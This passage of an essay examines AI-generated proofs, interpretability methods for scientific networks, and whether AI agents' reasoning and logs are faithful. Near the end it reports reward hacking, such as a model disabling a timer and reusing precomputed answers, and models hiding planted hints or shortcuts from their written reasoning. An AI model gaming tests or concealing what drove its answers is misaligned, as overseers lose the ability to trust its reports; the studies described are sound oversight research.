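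Factoring 8,051 is a small example of what a digestion adds. Multiplying 83 by 97 proves that they are factors of 8,051 but doesn't help anyone factor another number. Someone who notices that 8,051 is 90<sup>2</sup> − 7<sup>2</sup> can see where the factors come from, because *a*<sup>2</sup> − *b*<sup>2</sup> = (*a* − *b*)(*a* + *b*). The same method works for many other numbers.

Weinreich, who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, was unimpressed by Tao's post because Tao disclosed that it reported thoughts he got from an AI system. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by passing each one's moves to the other, and learns nothing from a win. He also argues that mathematicians come to understand an argument properly by writing it themselves.

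An explanation's origin does not seem to be a good reason to reject it. If readers can follow the explanation and confirm that it is true, it has the same standing as Kekulé's ring. Weinreich's point about writing is stronger, since someone who passes on an explanation may understand it less well than they seem to. Mathematicians could test that person's understanding by asking them to apply the idea to a new case.

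### What a proof is for

Philosophers and mathematicians began arguing about such proofs in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries with a common border share a colour. Appel and Haken showed that every map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of these arrangements could occur in a smallest map that needed a fifth colour, so no map needs a fifth colour. A computer checked the arrangements because there were too many details for a person to go through.

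The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem changed the meaning of "proof". Mathematicians had expected a proof to be surveyable, meaning that a person could go through it from beginning to end. If they accepted the theorem, he thought, they were relying partly on a kind of experiment with a computer. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, sees in the controversy a distinction that mathematicians usually leave unstated: a proof can certify that a conclusion follows without making clear why it holds.

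Georges Gonthier's formal version of the proof of the four color theorem, completed in 2005, removed most of the reasons to doubt the computer's work, but it did not make the theorem easier to understand. The geometer William Thurston had already concluded in 1994 that the controversy came less from doubt than from mathematicians' desire to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true. He measured success in mathematics by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

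In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (December 2026), the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede apply a similar standard to the Riemann proof. They hold that proofs can serve their purpose because people can understand and share them. A mathematician who reads a proof gets a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it, since she could in principle check all of it herself. She also gets ideas she can discuss and use elsewhere. Formal proofs are widely regarded as the ideal because a machine can check them without understanding anything. De Toffoli and Duede think the large number of AI-generated formal proofs may lead mathematicians to adopt a different ideal.

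In Duede's knot example, only the discovery was opaque, because mathematicians wrote a proof they could read. With the Riemann hypothesis, the justification itself is unreadable, though that does not make it unsound. The word "empty" in the article's title is too strong, because the Lean code lets anyone check the theorem without taking Alpöge's word for it, which is much of what De Toffoli and Duede value in a proof. Their claim that the proof has not yet given people any insight is better supported.

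Tao had anticipated such a case a few months earlier. In an essay based on a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians (Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*), he begins with the goal of solving as many open problems as possible, and improves it each time he finds a way to meet it without achieving much. He ends with five stages:

1. Somebody generates a proof.
2. People or computers verify it.
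3. Somebody explains it clearly enough for other mathematicians to follow.
4. The community digests and accepts it, which means that mathematicians use its ideas in their own work.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory, in textbooks that give it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

Tao regards the last stage as the slowest and the most valuable. It also helps AI systems, which learned mathematics from theories that people had organised in this way. He warns that AI will speed up the early stages much more than the later ones, so proofs will accumulate faster than people can absorb them. Even good AI writing may not solve this, because it can be too smooth to show readers where the difficulty lies. Human authors reveal the difficulty when they apologise for an awkward step or treat one lemma with unusual care.

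The Riemann proof passed the first two stages by 21 November and was still at the third in early December. Tao has proposed that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof nobody can explain should count as incomplete even if a computer has verified it.

### The value of knowing that a theorem is true

A verified theorem is useful before anyone understands its proof. Hales writes that he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". Someone who uses a theorem in a calculation needs it to be true, but may never read its proof, even if the proof is easy to follow.

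Testing for primes is a good example. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast way to decide whether a large number is prime, but it was guaranteed to always give the right answer only if a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis was true. This version is about a family of functions that describe, among other things, how many primes end in each digit. Alpöge's code also proves it, and Sutherland's checks covered that proof. Miller's method is now guaranteed to be correct, as a slower method has been since 2002, and people can use it without understanding the proof. Many other theorems assume some form of the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption wherever the new proof covers it.

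Correctness also matters a great deal to people who want to understand a proof, because they waste their time if they study an argument that fails. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, another mathematician's 940-page draft proof of the hypothesis became public, and readers reported problems in it within hours. People who study the Lean proof already know that its argument works.

For these reasons, Tao's word "incomplete" seems right for the work mathematicians still have to do, but not for the state of the evidence. If his rule about publication kept verified theorems out of use, that would be a real drawback. Heidari and Mohseni's label for such results in science, "verified but not yet understood", fits this case better. Tao's rule still makes sense as a way to assign credit, because it would reward the people who explain the proofs.

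### Why science has no kernel

A small program can certify a proof that nobody understands, but no program can do the same for a new drug or a theory of ageing, because it would have to check claims against the physical world.

A formal proof contains everything needed to judge whether it is correct. The definitions specify what the theorem is about, and the rules specify which steps are allowed. If the axioms are true and every step is valid, the theorem must be true. De Toffoli and Duede write that proof secures agreement in a way that scientific evidence cannot.

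In an empirical science, most of what bears on a claim is not in the file that a program checks. A program could check that a drug trial's statistics follow from its data, but not that nurses recorded every heart attack or that the tablets contained the right substance. Even perfect data would not prove a conclusion the way axioms prove a theorem, because scientists infer from the patients in a trial to patients in general. A later trial can overturn that inference even if nobody made an error in the first.

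The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of liquids such as water. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a proof, developed with AI, that under these equations a flow that starts out smooth can reach unlimited speed within a finite time. They also supplied a Lean version of the proof. A kernel can certify that the equations have this consequence, but not that real water behaves this way. Real water can't move infinitely fast, and the equations ignore the fact that water consists of molecules, so they must stop describing water at some point before the speed becomes infinite. A proof from the equations can't establish where that happens, so physicists have to find out by experiment.

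For the Riemann hypothesis, the kernel could check everything except whether the formal statement matched what people meant. Experts can check that for a theorem by reading a few lines. For a claim about nature, scientists have to check whether the model matches the world, which is most of the work of science. They have partial substitutes for a kernel, such as the CASP trials for protein structures and randomised trials for drugs, but each can take months or years and covers only the kinds of case that people have tested.

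## Explaining what a model has learned about the world

A network that predicts nature well must have learned some regularity in its training data that scientists may not know yet. If they could extract it from the network, they could test it, teach it and use it elsewhere. *Interpretability* research tries to find out which computations inside a trained network produce its outputs. As Oh and Jin argued, identifying these computations is not enough for a scientific explanation, because an accurate account of a network can still be wrong about nature.

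### From the network to nature

Researchers who look inside a network usually report a feature, such as a group of atoms in a molecule or a pattern in the network's internal numbers. The feature explains something about nature only if two links hold:

1. *The feature drives the network's output.* Researchers can show this by changing the feature and seeing whether the output changes.
2. *The feature corresponds to a cause in the world.* Scientists can show this by experiment, which usually means changing the real thing and seeing what happens.

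Suppose chemists test several thousand molecules against a bacterium and train a network on the results. Most of the active molecules are variants of one early success that happened to contain a chlorine atom, so nearly all of them have chlorine in the same place. A ring of atoms elsewhere in the molecule kills the bacterium, but the network may predict activity from the chlorine. If researchers delete the chlorine from the network's input, the predicted activity drops, which shows that the network relies on it. If chemists then make the molecule without chlorine, it kills the bacterium just as well, so the chlorine is not the cause. Testing the network on more molecules from the same collection would not reveal the mistake, because the active ones would contain chlorine too.

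Kevin McCloskey, Lucy Colwell and colleagues showed in 2019 that networks make this kind of mistake. They invented rules for which molecules would bind to a protein, so that they knew the right answer, and trained networks on molecules labelled by those rules. Some networks classified every test molecule correctly but had learned misleading correlations, so the researchers could construct molecules that those networks misclassified.

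The University of Bonn's *AI in the natural sciences* (2025) summarises the computational chemist Jürgen Bajorath's warning about such cases. He imagines a network that recognises cars by the aerial on the roof. People can see that this is a poor criterion because they know what a car is, but an alien could not. Chemists are often in the alien's position, since networks can find correlations that nobody has noticed. To learn whether a feature causes the activity, they have to make and test the proposed molecule, others that share the feature and, as the chlorine example shows, close relatives that lack it.

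These experiments are slow and expensive, so Bajorath recommends first asking whether the feature could plausibly be responsible. This is a sensible way to choose what to test, but the more surprising a finding is, the less plausible it will seem. Chemists who relied on this check alone would tend to reject the discoveries they most wanted from the network.

### Scoring the parts of an input

*Feature attribution* gives each part of an input a score for its contribution to the output. One common method uses the rate at which the output *f* changes as part *x*<sub>*i*</sub> changes, and calculates the score

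*x*<sub>*i*</sub> × ∂*f*/∂*x*<sub>*i*</sub>

In a simple weighted sum, this score is exactly what each part adds to the total. In a neural network, the rate differs from one input to another, so the score can mislead. Suppose a network predicts full activity for any molecule that contains at least one of two chemical groups. If a molecule contains both, a small change to either makes no difference, so both groups score zero even though the prediction depends only on them. Deleting either group alone also has no effect. Researchers would have to delete both together to see what the prediction depends on.

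Attribution can therefore find candidates for the first link with little computation, and researchers should then test them by changing the input. In a search for antibiotics published in December 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues did this and then ran laboratory tests. They measured whether 39,312 compounds stopped the growth of the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and whether they harmed human cells. They trained networks on the results and used them to score about 12 million other compounds. For each promising compound, a search program looked for a smaller part of the molecule that the networks still scored as active.

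The team then tested 283 compounds in the laboratory. The active ones came disproportionately from the families of molecules that the search had picked out. One family worked against strains that resist the antibiotic methicillin and reduced infections in mice. This is good evidence that the highlighted structures are related to the activity, although it came from the same team. The networks did not show how the compounds kill bacteria. The team learned from separate experiments that the compounds seem to disrupt a chemical gradient across the bacterium's membrane.

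### Reading and changing internal numbers

Researchers can also study a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. The simplest tool is a *linear probe*. Researchers run many inputs through the network and look for a weighted sum of the activations that predicts a quantity they already know, such as the distance between two planets. They usually measure success with *R*<sup>2</sup>, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

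A high probe score shows that the network's activations contain the information, but the network may not use that information, which could be a by-product of something else. Probes are also limited to what researchers thought to look for.

An *intervention* is a better test of the first link. Researchers change the activations while the network is running and see how the output changes. Lu and colleagues copied activations from one protein's run into another's and turned a predicted helix into a hairpin. Other researchers set a feature to zero or strengthen it. Interventions can push a network into a state that no real input would produce, so they have to be modest or realistic to be informative.

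Researchers often do not know in advance which features to look for. A *sparse autoencoder* can suggest some. It is a second, smaller network that translates the first network's activations into a much longer list of features and then back again. *Sparse* means that only a few features on the list may be active for any one input. If *x* is the original set of activations, *x̂* the reconstruction and *c*<sub>*i*</sub> the strength of feature *i*, a typical training program minimises

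‖*x* − *x̂*‖<sup>2</sup> + *λ*(|*c*<sub>1</sub>| + |*c*<sub>2</sub>| + …)

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains how a sparse autoencoder differs from an ordinary one, which compresses its input into a shorter list. Researchers hope each feature will stand for one thing that people can recognise. They name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly.

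The name given to a feature is a hypothesis, and it may hold only for the examples that suggested it. Evo 2 is a network trained on DNA, and its developers found a feature that seemed to mark prophages, which are viruses whose DNA has become part of a bacterium's. *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for finding prophages, includes a test of this feature on other genomes. In some genomes it was active in the prophages and almost nowhere else, but in others it was noisy or active in the wrong places. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, a detector that used the feature scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2. The feature is clearly related to prophages, but it isn't reliable enough to be called a prophage detector.

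Researchers can also intervene on sparse features. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, studied two networks trained on gene activity in individual cells. Kendiukhov set 120 features to zero, one at a time, and measured the effect on every later feature. This produced a map of 96,892 connections. Biological databases list shared functions or interactions for 51% to 69% of the connected pairs, roughly three to six times the share expected by chance. But Kendiukhov had chosen features that already had a biological label. With 20 features chosen at random, the share fell to 22% to 26%, still at least 2.5 times chance.

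These interventions show that one feature affects another inside the network, which Kendiukhov distinguishes from causation in the cell. Agreement with the databases suggests that the networks have learned some known biology, but a connection that no database lists could be a discovery or an error. Biologists would have to switch off the gene in a real cell to find out which.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

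AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became much stronger than any human player. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero uses and people do not, and to teach them to grandmasters.

AlphaZero compares many possible continuations before it chooses a move. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and several that it rejected, and looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated them. If *z*<sup>+</sup> stands for the activations at some point in the preferred continuation and *z*<sup>−</sup> for those at the same point in a rejected one, they wanted a vector *v* such that

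*v* · *z*<sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sup>−</sup>

at every step. For some concepts they reversed the inequality, because players also choose a plan in order to avoid something. Many vectors can satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which tends to leave out irrelevant activations. They called each such vector a concept.

Most of the candidate concepts were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them. For each candidate, they looked for an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this early version on some of these positions and tested it on others. They dropped the candidate if they found no suitable early version or if that version couldn't learn the concept, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because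 activations from human games could represent those concepts about as well as activations from AlphaZero's own games.

The evidence for the first link is mixed. When Schut and colleagues strengthened some concept vectors inside AlphaZero, it solved more puzzles on the corresponding themes. But human players already knew these themes, and solved puzzles exist for them. For the new concepts, the researchers relied on how they had found the vectors and on the student network, which improved more from studying a concept's positions than from studying random positions from AlphaZero's games.

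Four grandmasters then solved puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations for them, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four improved, but these percentages are based on few puzzles. The first three grandmasters each attempted 12 puzzles at each stage and the fourth attempted 16, so the fourth's improvement was one extra correct answer. Together, their correct answers rose from 13 out of 52 to 24 out of 52. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that difficulty varied, so the later puzzles may also have been easier.

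In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to attack, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated to the same square. The pawn's advance left a weakness near Black's king, and in one continuation this allowed White to give up the queen for two lesser pieces and still have the better position. The grandmaster called the idea clever and could explain its point. This player found none of AlphaZero's moves for that concept before studying it and two out of four afterwards. For another concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but not in one afterwards.

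Encouragingly, the result shows that strong players can learn from examples without anyone first putting the vector into words. It does not quite show that they learned the particular concepts. They may have become better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general, and the study had no comparison group that practised on random positions from AlphaZero's games to rule this out.

Chess is also a favourable case for the second link. The rules are known exactly, so players can test a plan by playing it out, against a strong program if necessary. Schut and colleagues instead used agreement with AlphaZero as their measure of a good move, which is reasonable because the program is so strong. Biologists who extract a concept from a network have no equally reliable way to check it.

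### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

Pleiades is a network with 7 billion parameters that the company Prima Mente built to analyse DNA and the chemical marks on it. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and researchers trained a classifier on top of Pleiades to recognise Alzheimer's disease from these fragments. In January 2026, *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, reported what the classifier seemed to rely on.

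Earlier studies had linked Alzheimer's to changes in methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, so the researchers expected the classifier to use it. Linear probes showed that Pleiades represented the methylation and length of each fragment. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder and used attribution to find which of the autoencoder's features mattered most to the classifier. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

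Next they tried to do without Pleiades. They calculated seven simple statistics about fragment length, such as the average, for each of 354 regions of the genome. From these 2,478 measurements they selected 11 that repeatedly helped distinguish patients from healthy people in their training data, and combined them in a logistic regression, a simple formula with one weight for each measurement. They tested it on 25 people from a separate group.

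The measure of success was the probability that the formula would give a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing gives 0.5. The results, with 95% confidence intervals, were:

- fragment length alone: 0.78 (0.56 to 0.95)
- methylation alone: 0.55 (0.29 to 0.79)
- fragment length, methylation and the cells' types combined: 0.84 (0.66 to 0.97)

The combined formula did no better than chance at recognising Parkinson's disease, which suggests it was not just detecting general brain damage.

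The intervals are too wide for the test to firmly establish that length is a better guide than methylation. The evidence for the first link is also incomplete, because attribution identified the nine features but Goodfire did not report switching them off to see whether the classifier failed.

This second gap matters less than it seems, because doctors can test the simple formula on new patients without using the network, just as geologists can test the aftershock formula. Researchers need the first link only to claim they have explained the network, or to use the explanation as a reason to trust the network's other predictions.

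No one has yet shown that the disease causes the difference in fragment length. The disease may change how DNA breaks up when cells die, or the fragments may differ because of how the samples were collected. Goodfire says that its analysis cannot distinguish these possibilities and that biologists would need experiments to do so. So far only the developers have confirmed the finding, in 25 people. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Prima Mente is now following people over time. Such studies could show whether fragment length gives early warning of the disease, but they could not show by themselves whether the disease causes the change.

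### Turning a network into a formula

Sometimes researchers can replace a network, or part of it, with a short equation. *Symbolic regression* searches for a formula that matches a set of inputs and outputs. The program combines variables, numbers and operations such as addition and division, keeps the combinations that fit best, and varies them. It can't try every combination, because even ten symbols can form ten billion strings of length ten. The program also penalises complicated formulas, since a long enough formula can fit almost anything.

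Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, used this method to recover Newton's law of gravitation from 30 years of data on the Sun, the planets and their larger moons. They proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a network to predict how each of the 31 bodies would accelerate. For every pair of bodies, one part of the network calculated a quantity that played the role of a force.
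2. The training program also adjusted a number for each body, which played the role of its mass.
3. They recorded the inputs and outputs of the force part and ran symbolic regression on them. The best formula had the force proportional to *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub>/*r*<sup>2</sup>, where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are the masses and *r* is the distance, as in Newton's law.
4. They used the formula to estimate the masses again, and the results nearly matched the true ones.

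The formula predicted the orbits more accurately than the network did. It also applies to galaxies, whereas the network is reliable only for systems like those in its training data.

But the researchers had built two of Newton's other laws into the network. It had to treat the forces between two bodies as equal and opposite, and calculate acceleration as force divided by mass. The part they opened could therefore hardly represent anything but a force. Lemos and colleagues say that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions, which is true, but these assumptions came from people who already knew the answer. The work tested the method and did not add to physics.

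The same approach has produced at least one new formula. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) describes a network trained on a detailed simulation of dark matter, the invisible material that makes up most of the matter in the universe. Symbolic regression gave a formula for how concentrated the dark matter is at a given place, based on the mass of nearby structures. Because the data came from a simulation, astronomers would need observations to show that the formula also describes the real universe.

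In *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023) studied a real system that physicists did not fully understand. They suspended 9 to 18 tiny plastic spheres in a dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas containing solid particles, and filmed the spheres' movements. In such a plasma, particle A may push B harder than B pushes A, because charged gas flows past each particle and leaves a wake below it.

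The researchers used three small networks, one each for the forces between particles, the forces from the surroundings and drag. Together, the networks accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the particles' acceleration, including in data not used in training. As the researchers point out, this shows only that the sum of the three forces is right. One network could have learned part of a force that another was meant to model.

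They therefore estimated each particle's mass in two ways, from the drag network and from the network for forces between particles. The two estimates agreed, which would be unlikely if the networks had divided the forces wrongly. The second network also gave equal and opposite forces for particles at the same height, as theory predicts, although its design did not require this.

Yu and colleagues then fitted a standard formula to the network's forces and found two departures from common assumptions. Physicists had usually treated the distance over which the plasma weakens the force as a property of the plasma alone, but it increased with the size of the particles. In the simplest theory, a particle's charge is proportional to its mass raised to the power 1/3, but in the experiments the exponent ranged from 0.30 to 0.80 and increased with gas pressure.

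This is probably the best example here of a network leading to new knowledge about nature. Each network represented a physical quantity from the start, and the measurements came from a laboratory. However, both mass estimates came from networks trained together on the same films, so comparing them tests consistency but is not a separate experiment. The formula was also only approximate, and the researchers could see its errors when they compared it with the network's forces. Another laboratory could test the findings by changing the particles' size or the gas pressure and measuring the forces directly.

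### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

These physicists chose networks whose parts corresponded to forces. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a general-purpose network would arrive at Newton's law without that help. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting their suns. The network predicted the planets' next positions almost perfectly, with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.9999, even in solar systems it had not trained on.

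Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a network that has learned a theory should apply it when learning a related task from a little data, as a physicist would. They tested this instead of looking for Newton's law in the activations. They gave the network some examples of the force on each planet and trained it briefly to predict the rest. Newton's law gives the force directly from the masses and the distance, so a network that already used the law should have learned the task easily.

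The network's predictions were poor. When the researchers ran symbolic regression on them for five different samples of solar systems, they got five different, nonsensical formulas. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which does not depend on distance. In another, it was proportional to sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>). Symbolic regression found the correct law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses and positions, so the method was not at fault. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on separate rules of thumb that worked for particular tasks.

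They found something similar with a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they trained it further to reconstruct the board, it often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as those on the right one. The network had apparently kept only the information it needed to predict legal moves.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame part of the failure on the setup used by Vafa and colleagues, who had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own symbol. The network therefore had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other. A probe recovered the coordinates from the network's representation of these symbols with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of only about 0.86. A network that represents positions this crudely can't accurately calculate the distances it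 needs to calculate gravity.

Liu and colleagues trained transformers on ordinary coordinates and added some noise to make them more stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could use:

| Past positions available | Probe for force (*R*<sup>2</sup>) | Probe for the shape of the ellipse (*R*<sup>2</sup>) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

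In networks given two past positions, the activations contained an almost exact value for the force, as in Newton's theory. In networks given 100, they contained the dimensions of the whole ellipse, as in the work of Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses but could not explain why. The networks given more past positions also made better predictions.

Someone who chose between these networks by accuracy would therefore have picked the one that resembled Kepler's description of orbits. An ellipse accurately describes a planet's orbit but does not explain what keeps the planet there. An astronomer could use the law of gravitation, but not the ellipse, to work out what would happen if another star passed close by.

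Liu and colleagues limited their networks to two positions because they knew that in Newton's theory two successive positions determine the next. Scientists looking for an unknown law would not know what limit to set. The evidence comes only from linear probes, which show that the networks encoded the force but not that they used it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they had to know what to look for when probing, and that a network that encodes the force has still not produced an equation.

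### Extracting causes from a predictive model

These experiments leave open whether people can get causal explanations from networks trained only to predict. Buijsman argues in *Causal scientific explanations from Machine Learning* that they can, with some reservations. He starts from the philosophical view that explaining an event means identifying its causes in a way that also answers what would have happened if things had been different. On this view, a model that supplies such causes supplies an explanation.

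Researchers have developed ways to replace a large network with a small causal model, a few variables with arrows showing which affect which. They guess a small model and match its variables to parts of the network. Then they change a variable in the small model, make the same change in the matching part of the network, and check whether the outputs still agree. In one test, a language model with 7 billion parameters had to determine whether a price lay between two amounts. A small model with at most two intermediate steps correctly predicted its answers in 85% of cases.

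If the network predicts something physical, such as temperature from carbon dioxide and sea ice, the small model will also be about these quantities. Buijsman proposes treating the small model as a candidate explanation of the climate. This proposal is more definite than Sullivan's because it requires people to find out what the network has learned.

He also explains why the candidate will often be wrong. One network predicted which patients with pneumonia would die, and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care, where better treatment helped more of them survive. A small causal model that matched the network perfectly would have an arrow from asthma to survival. The lower risk is correct for patients with asthma who receive the care hospitals usually give them. But a doctor who concluded that asthma protects people might send such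 a patient home, which could be fatal.

Buijsman describes the extra care as a *confounder*, a variable that affects both a supposed cause and its supposed effect. For example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and drownings. Strictly speaking, the extra care was a step between asthma and survival rather than a confounder. Either way, the network had no information about treatment, so nobody could find the real reason by studying the network. Adding treatment to the data would help in this case, but researchers can add only the variables they have thought of. Networks can also violate known physical laws. One climate network did not conserve energy, and a causal model extracted from it would have the same fault.

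Other machine-learning methods deal with confounders directly. *Double machine learning* estimates the effect of a treatment *T* on an outcome *y* when other variables *X* affect both. Researchers train one model to predict *y* from *X* and another to predict *T* from *X*, then compare the two models' errors. If patients who received more treatment than predicted also did better than predicted, the treatment probably helped. One study used this method and found that chemical dispersants helped bacteria break down spilled oil in very salty water but hindered them in less salty water.

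For this to work, researchers have to know which variables belong in *X* and which way the arrows point. Programs that try to learn the arrows from data are unreliable. Buijsman describes one that researchers ran 100 times on the same data. It drew one arrow correctly in 54 runs and backwards in 35. In 95 runs it included an arrow that should not have been there, so researchers could not have spotted the mistake by checking whether the program gave the same answer each time. They could find it by running an experiment in which they change the variable the arrow starts from and see whether the variable it points to changes.

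## Whether an AI's record of its own work can be relied on

Interpretability researchers can still identify only parts of what a network computes. But AI agents that do research leave records that people can read without analyzing the network itself. These records could come close to the causal trace that Leahy wanted if they match what the agent did.

### Three kinds of record

Suppose an agent compares the activity of a gene in patients and in healthy people, and reports that it is higher in the patients. It can leave three records of this work:

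- *Written reasoning.* Most recent language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Here the agent writes that it will exclude two samples because they look contaminated.
- *A log of actions.* Software around the model records the code it ran, the data it read and the results it got back. The log shows that the agent first compared all the samples, found no clear difference, excluded two and ran the comparison again.
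- *Links from claims to sources.* The figure in the report points to the output of the second comparison.

| Record | What it shows if it is accurate | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Why the agent took each step | Whether the reasons were good ones |
| Log of actions | What the agent did and in what order, including failed attempts | Why it did so |
| Links to sources | Which result or publication each claim rests on | Whether the source is sound, and what the report left out |

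In the example, the link is accurate and the samples may have looked contaminated. But only the log shows that the agent excluded them after a disappointing result, and that timing is a good reason to distrust the finding.

### Testing written reasoning with a planted hint

Researchers can't compare a model's written reasoning with everything the network computed. They can make one particular thing influence the answer and see whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 models with public weights on 498 multiple-choice questions, including 198 on graduate-level science. The test had four steps:

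1. Young asked each model a question and recorded its answer.
2. Young asked again, adding a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint attributed that answer to a Stanford professor, another told the model that it had chosen the answer in an earlier conversation, and another claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key.
3. Young kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, since the hint had probably caused the switch.
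4. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the reasoning and judged whether it acknowledged relying on the hint.

Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the hint was acknowledged in the reasoning in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and it was not consistently higher for larger models. The rate was 79.4% when the hint was the stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when it was the model's own supposed earlier answer.

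In 2025 Chen and colleagues had reported much lower rates, 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, but the increase doesn't show that models have become more faithful, because Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed in the meantime.

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the judge. Young also used a second method, which counted reasoning as faithful if it contained certain phrases, such as a mention of the professor's belief, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of models. For the professor hint, this method gave 97.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4 gave 53.9%. A model can mention the professor and then present the answer as its own conclusion, so the two methods partly measure different things. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing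 how faithfulness was defined.

Scientists also need to know about influences that lead an AI to a right answer. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model reported harmful hints 94.6% of the time but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If a research agent behaved like this, it might recall a result from a published paper and present it as derived from new data. The result would be correct, but readers would overestimate how strongly the new data supported it.

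A finished report may reveal even less than the reasoning. Using a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A more mundane explanation is that the models were asked to select an answer, not to say what had influenced them. Either way, a reader who sees only the final answer will usually miss the influence.

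Other researchers alter the reasoning itself. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a path from the prompt, through the written steps, to the answer. If the prompt also affects the answer directly, the written steps may be a rationalisation. One way to test this is to insert a mistake into a step and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models and found that the effect varied widely between tasks.

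*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, a 2026 paper, reports a related experiment in which researchers inserted a sentence into a model's reasoning that told it to leave an expected item, such as Einstein, out of its answer. Some of the sentences gave a plausible reason and others an outrageous one, such as hatred of humans. The inserted text affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. Leahy's complaint about explanations that a model gives afterwards therefore still applies, and people who want to know why an agent did something should read what it wrote at the time before they ask it.

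Passing a hint test shows only that a model mentions the kinds of influence that researchers thought to plant. Automatic measures of faithfulness do not solve this problem, since *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) finds that they fail when models are wrong, which is when people most need them. An agent's statement that it is about to exclude inconvenient data is strong evidence of a problem, but the absence of such a statement is only weak evidence that there is no problem.

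### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Developers can weaken this evidence by accident. During training, a program scores a model's work and adjusts the model towards higher scores. Models sometimes find a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. In June 2025, for example, the evaluation group METR asked OpenAI's o3 to speed up some code. As Mo recounts, the model instead found previously calculated answers and disabled the timer.

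An obvious remedy is to penalise shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which such a penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model can avoid this kind of penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

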